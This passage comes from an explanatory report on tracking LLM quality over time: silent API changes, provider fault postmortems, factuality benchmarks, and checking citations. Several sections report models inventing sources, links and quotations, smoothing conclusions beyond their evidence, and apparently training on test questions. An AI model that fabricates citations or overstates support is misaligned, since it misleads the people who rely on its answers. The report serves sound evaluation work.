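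Response length would have been a useful clue to why GPT-4's score on the prime-number questions changed. Its answers shrank from an average of 821 characters to about 4, because the June version ignored the instruction to reason and just answered "No". Average length, the share of refusals and the share of badly formatted responses are easy to record, and a sudden change in one of them often narrows down the possible causes.

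Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that customers could choose between, so their study is not evidence of secret changes, though people sometimes cite it that way. Chishti and colleagues, for example, describe the fall in working code as happening without a change of version. Finding out whether a provider has changed something without changing the model's name takes a different method.

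### Detecting a change from one token

Running an office's 400 questions every hour would be expensive, and a small change in the model might not change the mark on any answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a more sensitive signal. A *log probability* is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token, so 67% becomes −0.40 and 24% becomes −1.43. Some services return these values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The values can change when the model's weights change, even if the model still picks the same token.

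The method has five steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", request one token of output with its log probabilities, and repeat this until there are *N* samples.
2. Collect another *N* samples later.
3. List every token that appears in any sample. If a sample lacks one of them, fill the gap with the lowest value in that sample, since the missing value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability in the earlier samples (*a<sub>i</sub>*) and the later ones (*b<sub>i</sub>*). With *n* tokens on the list, calculate *S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |*a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*|.
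5. Shuffle all 2*N* samples, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and calculate *S* again. Do this many times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.40, −1.43 and −2.41 to −0.46, −1.33 and −2.33. The differences are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08, so *S* is 0.08. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.08 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003, and something has very probably changed.

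The shuffling, which statisticians call a permutation test, is necessary because log probabilities vary from one request to the next, for the same reasons that answers vary at a temperature of zero. If nothing has changed, which samples came first doesn't matter, and the real *S* should be similar to the values calculated from the shuffled samples.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because further training usually alters all of a model's weights, which affects its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point. To test the method, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, some with a little extra training and others with weights removed or random noise added. They compared it with two other methods and scored all three by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher reading for a changed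 model than for an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much more certain than the difference in accuracy. Log-probability tracking was clearly more sensitive to very small changes, though, and could detect a single step of extra training.

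Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 *endpoints*, each a particular model at a particular provider. They used a much stricter rule than a *p*-value. They compared each day's samples with the previous day's and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in models with downloadable weights, which customers might have expected to be the most stable, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

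The changes are still only suspected because no provider confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius, two hosting companies, replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The method cannot show whether answers got worse. A single step of extra training would probably leave all 400 of the permit office's marks unchanged. On one endpoint, the reported tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which looks like a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. An alarm is still a good reason to run the reference set that day instead of waiting for the weekly test.

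It can also miss changes that matter, such as an adjustment that makes the model stop writing sooner, which may not affect the first token. Only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. During the study, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which raises the cost.

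### When a service returns only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a second method that needs only the tokens the model returns. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, tiny rounding differences decide which one appears, so the model might begin with "The" half the time and "Yes" the other half. Even a small change in the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same first token every time.

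To find such prompts, the program sends many very short inputs three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one output. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes only three samples per prompt and calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. If "The" and "Yes" each had 50% and "The" now has 100%, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

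In tests on nine small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 for $67. Log-probability tracking is even cheaper where a service allows it. The researchers found near-ties on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

The later study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them: on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The later study chose cheap endpoints and used a different detection rule, so the higher rate doesn't mean that changes have become more common.

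### Faults that providers have explained

Providers' reports show the kinds of problems these methods have to deal with. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the software that served Claude. The first, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the system distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, sometimes made the software discard the most likely token.

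Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Misrouted requests may also have been too rare to lower average accuracy noticeably. If misrouted answers were ten points less accurate, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points in the worst hour and by less than a tenth of a point in early August. A 400-question test can't reliably detect either drop. Hourly log-probability samples could easily have missed the problem too, because at the early August misrouting rate of 0.8%, they would have included a misrouted request on only about one day in six.

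Trying a second host would have helped more, because the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and the stray characters never appeared on other companies' platforms. The characters were also easy to search for, and Anthropic now checks for them before it releases new software. An office can run a similar check on every answer it gives residents.

Anthropic had a different kind of trouble in spring 2026, this time with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model:

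- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten waiting times.
- From 26 March, a bug made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour.
- On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words and the text between actions to 25.

The API, through which programs reach the model directly, was unaffected, so log-probability tracking there would have found nothing, no matter how often it was run.

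The length limit had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers identified it by *ablation*, removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The permit office can test its own prompt this way if it repeats the runs enough times to detect a difference that small.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff and the public were using different versions of Claude Code, and that the bug appeared only in sessions resumed after a break. An office should therefore test the version that residents use, and include some conversations that are resumed after a break. InfoQ also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code before studying it. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms match well, and she could document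 them only because she had kept the files.

An investigation may also find several causes rather than one. After complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no single large fault. The team attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

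### When the people who judge answers change

Anthropic's users were right both times, but complaints can also increase when the model hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors there compare answers from two unnamed models and can pick the better one, call a tie or choose "both are bad". The study used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

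When the same two models were compared, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. People's preferences between the two models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in the first months after the study period began in May 2023, but the site had few votes then, and 92% of the votes in the study date from 2024.

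The trend was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points on easy English questions. They did not have the text of the questions, so they can't rule out that people had begun to ask harder questions in some subtler way. But individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month, and those who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The data identify voters by network address, so some of these "individuals" may be several people. A likely explanation is that people had grown used to better models. The researchers can't tell from the votes whether people wanted better answers or just noticed more of the flaws.

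Because the drift was similar for most models, the researchers could correct each model's results using the others. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without this correction, an operator tracking each model separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 had got worse.

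Marking against a reference answer leaves less room for this kind of drift than asking whether an answer is good. Drift could still affect the permit office if people rate the assistant's answers for clarity or helpfulness, or decide whether a partial answer should pass. The office can guard against this by mixing about a hundred old answers, unlabelled, into each batch. Suppose raters accept 90% of new answers in January and 84% in June, while their acceptance of the old answers falls from 88% to 83%. Acceptance fell six points for the new answers and five for the old ones, so only about one point could be a real decline, and with samples of this size that could easily be chance.

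The stored answers must concern facts that haven't changed, because a rater who rejects "$60" in August is correct and hasn't become stricter. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted figure alongside the raw one. The adjusted figure is the right one for finding a fault, but if residents now expect more from the assistant than they did in January, the raw figure better measures their satisfaction.

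## What repeated public tests have found

The permit office's own questions measure how accurate its assistant is. Public tests put the same questions to dozens of models, so they can show whether language models in general are becoming more accurate. But the organisers of these tests also revise questions, replace graders and change prompts, so a published score can rise or fall for any of the reasons that the office's score can. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), few leading developers themselves publish results on tests of "responsible AI", a category in which the report includes factuality, although almost all publish results on tests of capability.

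### Answering from memory

SimpleQA Verified contains 1,000 short questions that models must answer without searching. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of them correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%. The 17.6-point gap is too large to be due to chance, which could explain about 4 points on a test of this size. A change in how often the models declined to answer could not explain the gap either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score of 55.6 implies that it attempted about 96% of the questions. Attempting the rest could have added at most 4 points.

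Two larger tests support this result. The Parametric part of Google's FACTS suite uses questions that interest many people and can be answered from Wikipedia (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). AA-Omniscience is a test of specialist knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its figures here come from a March 2026 version of the company's results page, *AA-Omniscience*.

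| Test without search | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 54.5% | 72.1% | 17.6 |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 | 63.2% | 76.4% | 13.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | 39.0% | 55.9% | 16.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro can almost certainly answer more factual questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made both the models and the first two tests, so those tests alone would leave room for doubt. But half of the FACTS Parametric questions are private, and an outside company wrote the AA-Omniscience questions and kept nine tenths of them private.

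Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored about 31% on FACTS Parametric, yet Claude led by at least 11 points on AA-Omniscience, whichever settings are compared. The two tests use different questions, and the models also differ in how readily they guess. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of SimpleQA Verified's questions when the prompt didn't encourage guessing. Plain accuracy gives no credit for declining, so a cautious model can appear to know less than it does.

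Epoch AI changed its prompt in August 2026, which removed most of this difference and started a new series. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on the test's questions.

The permit office can learn little from these results about an assistant that can look things up, because models with web search already score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified.

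### The four parts of FACTS

Google's suite covers search and three other tasks, and gives each its own score:

- *Parametric* questions test memory. One asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.
- *Search* has 1,884 questions, many of which need several searches in a row. One asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. Every model uses the same search tool.
- *Grounding* tests whether a long response keeps to a document supplied in the prompt.
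- *Multimodal* has 1,522 questions about images, such as the genus of a butterfly in a photograph.

Each part has public and private questions. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, keeps the private ones and runs the tests, and automatic graders mark the responses. The overall FACTS score is the average of the four parts. These are the results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 for two pairs of models:

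| Accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 63.2% | 76.4% | 55.8% | 43.2% |
| Search | 63.9% | 83.8% | 77.7% | 62.4% |
| Grounding | 74.2% | 69.0% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Multimodal | 46.9% | 46.1% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
| FACTS score | 62.1 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 49.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score of the 15 models, 6.7 points above its predecessor. In its announcement, Google DeepMind emphasised that the error rate had fallen by 55% on Search and 35% on Parametric. But the Grounding score fell by 5.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points. Grounding is the part most like the permit office's task, where the model should answer from the pages it is given. An office that changed models because of the overall score could have ended up with an assistant that more often gave answers its pages didn't support.

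GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on all four parts of FACTS, and three of the drops are far too large to be chance. The questions and graders were the same, so the cause must be the models or how the testers ran them. The reasoning setting may well matter, because GPT-5.1 answered 29% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly with reasoning turned off and 38% with it set to high. The FACTS results don't list this setting for either model, so they are weak evidence that GPT-5.1 at its best was worse than GPT-5 at its best.

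The Multimodal scores need more caution because the grader is weaker. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the reference answer, the image or common knowledge. Cheng and colleagues compared the grader with people and found that it had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 83% when judging whether a response covered the essential facts. By the earlier formula, a true rise of 10 points in complete responses would appear as a rise of less than 5. The grader was better at judging contradictions, with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 78%.

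The marking is also strict. One response described a mural correctly on all four essential points but failed because it put the artist's signature in the wrong place and said it was white instead of black. A score of 46% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the responses got the main point wrong.

FACTS scores can show change over time within one part of the test, as long as that part's questions and graders stay the same. The graders for one part, Grounding, changed in its second and current version, so its scores shouldn't be compared with those from the first.

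### AA-Omniscience and the penalty for guessing

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded unclear ones. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many possible answers, so the model narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

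The model receives no tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A grader then marks each response correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct. The main score is the penalty score with *w* = 1, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that answered no questions would score 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 0 would have placed fourth out of 36 models at the launch.

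Artificial Analysis has since tested many more models. The rows for September and late 2026 come from its *AA-Omniscience* and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The highest score and highest accuracy in a row may belong to different models.

| Date | Questions | Grader | Highest score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% |
| March 2026 | 6,000 | A Gemini Flash model | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 56% |
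| September 2026 | 6,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% |
| Late 2026 | 3,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 79% |

Much of the early rise in the main score came from models declining more questions. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 and Gemini 3 Pro 16, although their accuracy was almost the same, at 55% and 56%. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which fell from about 40% of all questions with the older model to about 22% with the newer one. The newer model was much better at declining questions it would otherwise have got wrong. That helps a resident who would have acted on a wrong answer, but the doubled score doesn't mean that the model's knowledge doubled.

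Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that the grader also changed during the first half of 2026, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, after Google withdrew the older model. This could explain why the accuracy of both Grok 4 and GPT-5 rose from 39% in the original paper to 41% on the March results page, although neither model's name had changed. New runs or corrected questions could also have contributed.

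GPT-5.6 Luna took over as grader in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) called the effect small because most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, an average of many tests. The small change in the index is poor evidence of the effect on AA-Omniscience, which made up only 12% of the index at the time. If the new grader had raised a model's accuracy by five points and lowered its rate of wrong answers among missed questions by five points, the index would have risen by only 0.6 points. Publishing AA-Omniscience scores for the same stored responses under both graders would be a better check.

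Even so, these changes cannot fully explain why the highest accuracy on the 6,000 questions rose from 39% to 67%. The graders may account for a few points. Later models could also have memorised the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis had published, but this would have added about six points at most, because the best models already knew some of the answers. Most of the remaining rise must come from models knowing more or guessing more successfully.

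### The October 2026 revision

By autumn 2026, some questions no longer distinguished between leading models because nearly all the models answered them correctly. According to its methodology page, Artificial Analysis removed these questions and the 600 published ones, added new questions, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The resulting version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, replaced the earlier test in October.

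Most models' scores fell as a result. For example, a model that answered 4,000 of the 6,000 questions correctly would score 67%. Removing 3,000 easy questions, of which it had answered 2,700 correctly, would leave it with 1,300 correct answers out of 3,000, or 43%, even though its answers had not changed. On the results page, Artificial Analysis charts models' scores on both versions and explains that the drop comes from the change in questions, not from the models.

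The revision also makes it unclear how much the best models improved when the top score rose from 44 to 67, because the two scores come from different sets of questions. Claude Fable 5.2 is very probably better than the September leaders, since it scored higher on the new test than any model had on the old one, even though most models scored lower on the new one.

When a Claude Fable model refuses a request under Anthropic's safety rules, an older Claude model can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the Intelligence Index's tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, and that the published scores included the older model's answers. Such scores measure the two models together. They are useful to customers who will use the models that way, but a change in the safety rules could change the scores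 even if neither model changed.

Version 1.1 again has a public part. At launch, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This shows that the two parts were equally hard, so a later model that does much better on the public part has probably memorised it.

The *hallucination rate* on these pages is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so a high rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate 12/21, or 57%. A far smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of 8%, which it can achieve by declining to answer most questions it doesn't know the answer to. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading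 models, probably using this definition.

### Questions about the news

Broadcasters have tested how well assistants answer questions about current news, which tests of memory can't measure. For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, published in February 2025, BBC journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions, told them to use BBC articles where possible, and reviewed the answers. The journalists found significant problems in 51% of them. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered or did not appear in the article.

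In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a larger study run with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the same four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with 31% of answers having serious ones such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, while 20% had major accuracy problems. The 45% figure includes sourcing problems, so it overstates how often the assistants got the facts wrong.

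Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Google could have lowered the overall rate by about ten percentage points by bringing Gemini to that level.

The second study added new broadcasters, countries and languages, so the fall from 51% to 45% is not evidence of improvement. A comparison limited to the BBC's answers is better, and it showed some improvement, though errors remained common. It still depends on journalists applying the same standard several months apart, which they could check by regrading answers from the first round without being told which round they came from.

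NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests chatbots more often. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, it takes ten false claims circulating online and puts each to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. In August 2025 it compared the results with those of a year earlier.

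| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

The share of responses that repeated false claims nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%, which NewsGuard attributed to chatbots searching an unreliable web instead of declining to answer. But debunking also became more common. Among responses that took a position, the false share rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%. If the chatbots would have been wrong 26% of the time on the questions they declined in 2024, about 8 points of the 17-point increase came from the end of non-answers and 9 from worse answers. The true split is unknown because the declined questions may have been harder.

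Each round also uses recent claims, so the ten used one year may be easier to debunk than the ten used another year. The 300 responses cover only ten claims, and responses about the same claim are likely to fail together. The third type of prompt also measures whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, which depends on its safety rules as well as its accuracy. NewsGuard's figures are good evidence that chatbots often repeated current falsehoods in August 2025, and that they had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard would need to repeat some of the old claims in each round and report the three types of prompt separately to show how much the chatbots' ability to recognise false claims had changed.

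## Checking the citations in an answer

Sourcing was the most common problem in the European broadcasters' study. A citation can fail by pointing to a page that never existed, has since disappeared, is about something else, or covers the right subject but doesn't contain the claim. Which of these errors a system can make depends partly on how it produces its citations.

### Three ways to produce a citation

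The simplest method is to have the model write citations as it answers. Developers put numbered passages in the context and tell the model to add the number of the supporting passage after each claim. The model generates these numbers just as it generates the rest of the answer, so it can write the wrong one or leave one out. If it has to write titles or web addresses, it can also invent them, as it did with "Permit Bulletin 14".

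Some systems return pointers instead. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits documents into sentences and links claims to the sentences they are based on, using character numbers in plain text or page numbers in a PDF. The software then copies the quotation from the document. In May 2026 Anthropic guaranteed that these citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents", which rules out invented sources and altered quotations. The model can still point to a sentence that doesn't support the claim. It can also make a claim with no pointer, so Anthropic tells developers who extract facts this way to check that each fact has a citation. The feature can't cite a scanned PDF with no extractable text, so the assistant can't cite the city's fee order if it is such a scan.

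The third method adds citations after the answer is finished, so they don't show how the model produced it. A second program searches for a page that matches each claim and cites it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, using ChatGPT and questions that Wikipedia can answer. ChatGPT was almost as accurate when it answered from memory as when it was given passages to use. But the citations added afterwards fully supported only 27% of its statements, compared with 74% when it cited passages as it wrote.

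That result doesn't prove the method unsound, because the program attached the closest passage without checking whether it supported the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a 2025 comparison of the two approaches by Saxena and colleagues, in which people found hallucination rates of 41% for citing while writing and 37% for citing afterwards.

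### Does the source exist, and does the link open?

A program can make these two checks without a language model. It requests the page and reads the server's reply, where code 200 means the page opened and 404 means the server couldn't find it. When a link fails, Rao and colleagues look it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy, the link is *stale*, meaning the page existed but is gone. If not, they classify it as hallucinated, or invented.

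In April 2026, they applied this to answers that ten systems had given to 100 research questions. Two of the ten were *research agents*, which search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. The others were models that could search while answering.

| System | Links that failed | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
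| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

These are 2025 systems, and newer ones may do better. Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent invented fewer than the average model with search. So the result is good evidence about Gemini's agent, but it only weakly supports a conclusion about research agents in general.

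Separating stale links from invented ones helps locate the fault. Two thirds of the OpenAI agent's failed links were stale, which suggests it found real pages through an out-of-date search index. None of GPT-4.1's 18 failed links had an archived copy, so the model was probably writing addresses from memory. Rao and colleagues treat their figures for invented links as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never copied also counts as invented, so the true figures could be lower.

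Many sites block automated requests, so a failed request doesn't always mean a dead page. When the researchers used a full browser to open a sample of pages whose requests had failed, 99.7% of those that had returned code 403 ("forbidden") were on working sites. A checker should therefore record these links as unknown. Counting them as working or dead can change the result substantially. In a second part of the study, 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, which limits automated requests. The model's failure rate was 8.5% if those links counted as working and 26.7% if they counted as dead.

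Rao and colleagues also gave three models a link checker called urlhealth and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool very likely helps, but these figures probably overstate how much. In their earlier tests, the researchers took links from the search tools' records rather than from the answers, and GPT-5.1 went from about 46 links per question to 11. Some of the improvement may therefore come from comparing a long list of search results with a short list of chosen citations. The paper's breakdown of GPT-5.1's links also puts 2.4% in the stale and invented groups, perhaps because it includes links that the model proposed and later dropped. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing the same bad links after checking them, in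 some cases for up to 14 rounds.

A citation's link may open but lead to a different work. In 2023, Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT for references on a medical topic and got five titles that didn't exist. Each came with an index number from PubMed, a catalogue of medical papers, but the numbers belonged to unrelated articles. Checking only that the links opened would have passed all five. For books and papers, the checker also needs to compare the cited title and authors with the catalogue's record.

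SourceCheckup, an automatic test of medical references that Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025, checks whether cited sources exist and whether they support the answer. According to Rao and colleagues, models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time, while models with retrieval avoided invented links. But *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, notes that answers with valid links in SourceCheckup were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. Patients therefore learn very little about the advice by checking that a link leads to a real medical journal.

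### Is the page on the subject, and does it support the claim?

These checks require someone, or a language model, to read the page. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran them on reports from 14 models. Their program extracts each sentence with its citation, fetches the page, and records whether the link works. A language model then judges whether the page is on the same subject as the sentence and whether it supports the facts. These are the results for five of the models:

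| Model | Link works | Page on the subject | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A permit office that checked only whether links worked and pages were on topic would see almost no difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, although they were 29 points apart on whether the cited pages supported their facts. Most of that gap is probably real, but strict grading lowers the absolute figures. A fact counts as unsupported if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it, or leaves the grader uncertain. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that puts one link after four sentences can be marked as unsupported four times. The relevance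 grader was given only 5,000 characters of each page and may have missed relevant text further down. The study describes 130 questions, but the models' success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the main comparison probably used 30 of them.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two models could use their search tools. With a limit of 2 uses, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited facts and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%. The paper's headline drop of 42% is the average of these two falls, in percentage points. Links still worked and pages were relevant at least 92% of the time.

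The researchers think the models became overloaded with information. That is plausible, but more searching probably also produces longer reports with more sentences per citation, and the scoring method penalises that. Separating the two explanations would require scoring only the sentences that have their own citation.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues defined the two standard measures of citation quality in 2023 for ALCE, the first public test to score citations automatically. One of them, *citation recall*, is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations. A claim counts as supported if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, entail it.

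*Citation precision* is the share of citations that are useful. A citation is useful if its claim is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it can't support the claim alone and the other citations support the claim without it.

Suppose the permit office's assistant answers a long question about fences with ten claims and eight citations.

| Claims | Citations on each | What the cited pages contain | Supported claims | Useful citations |
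|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | The whole claim | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 2 | Half of the claim each | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 | 2 | One has the whole claim, the other is about street stalls | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 6 | 1 | Half of the claim | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 0 | | 0 of 4 | |
| Total | 8 citations | | 5 of 10 | 6 of 8 |

Recall is 50% and precision is 75%. A resident who checks every link can confirm half of the answer, and a quarter of the citations are useless under this definition.

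Other studies use the same names for different calculations, so a published figure is hard to interpret without its definition. ALCE treats every sentence as needing a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, first checks whether a sentence without a citation needs one. If claim 10 were just "Good luck with your fence!", it would not count, and recall would rise to 5/9, or 56%. *DEEPRUBRIC* also accepts a citation if the page contains some key points of the claim, so the citation on claim 6 would pass and precision would be 7/8, or 88%. Onweller and colleagues judge each citation alone, so both citations on claim 4 would fail and the score under their method would be 4/8, or 50%.

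Neither measure shows whether the answer is good. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get near-perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it. These scores can therefore supplement accuracy on the reference set but can't replace it. In the original ALCE tests, about half of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers to open-ended questions weren't fully supported by their citations, but those models are more than three years old.

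### Conclusions that are stronger than the evidence

Recall can also count a claim as supported when one cited page supports it and another qualifies it. Suppose one city page lists ten working days for a fence permit and another lists six weeks for corner lots. If the assistant cites both for "Permits take ten working days", a checker that looks for support will find it on the first page and can miss the exception for corner lots.

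Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this *smoothing*. They extract a report's main conclusions and have one language model collect supporting evidence from all the cited pages. A second model collects evidence that limits or contradicts each conclusion. A third compares each conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

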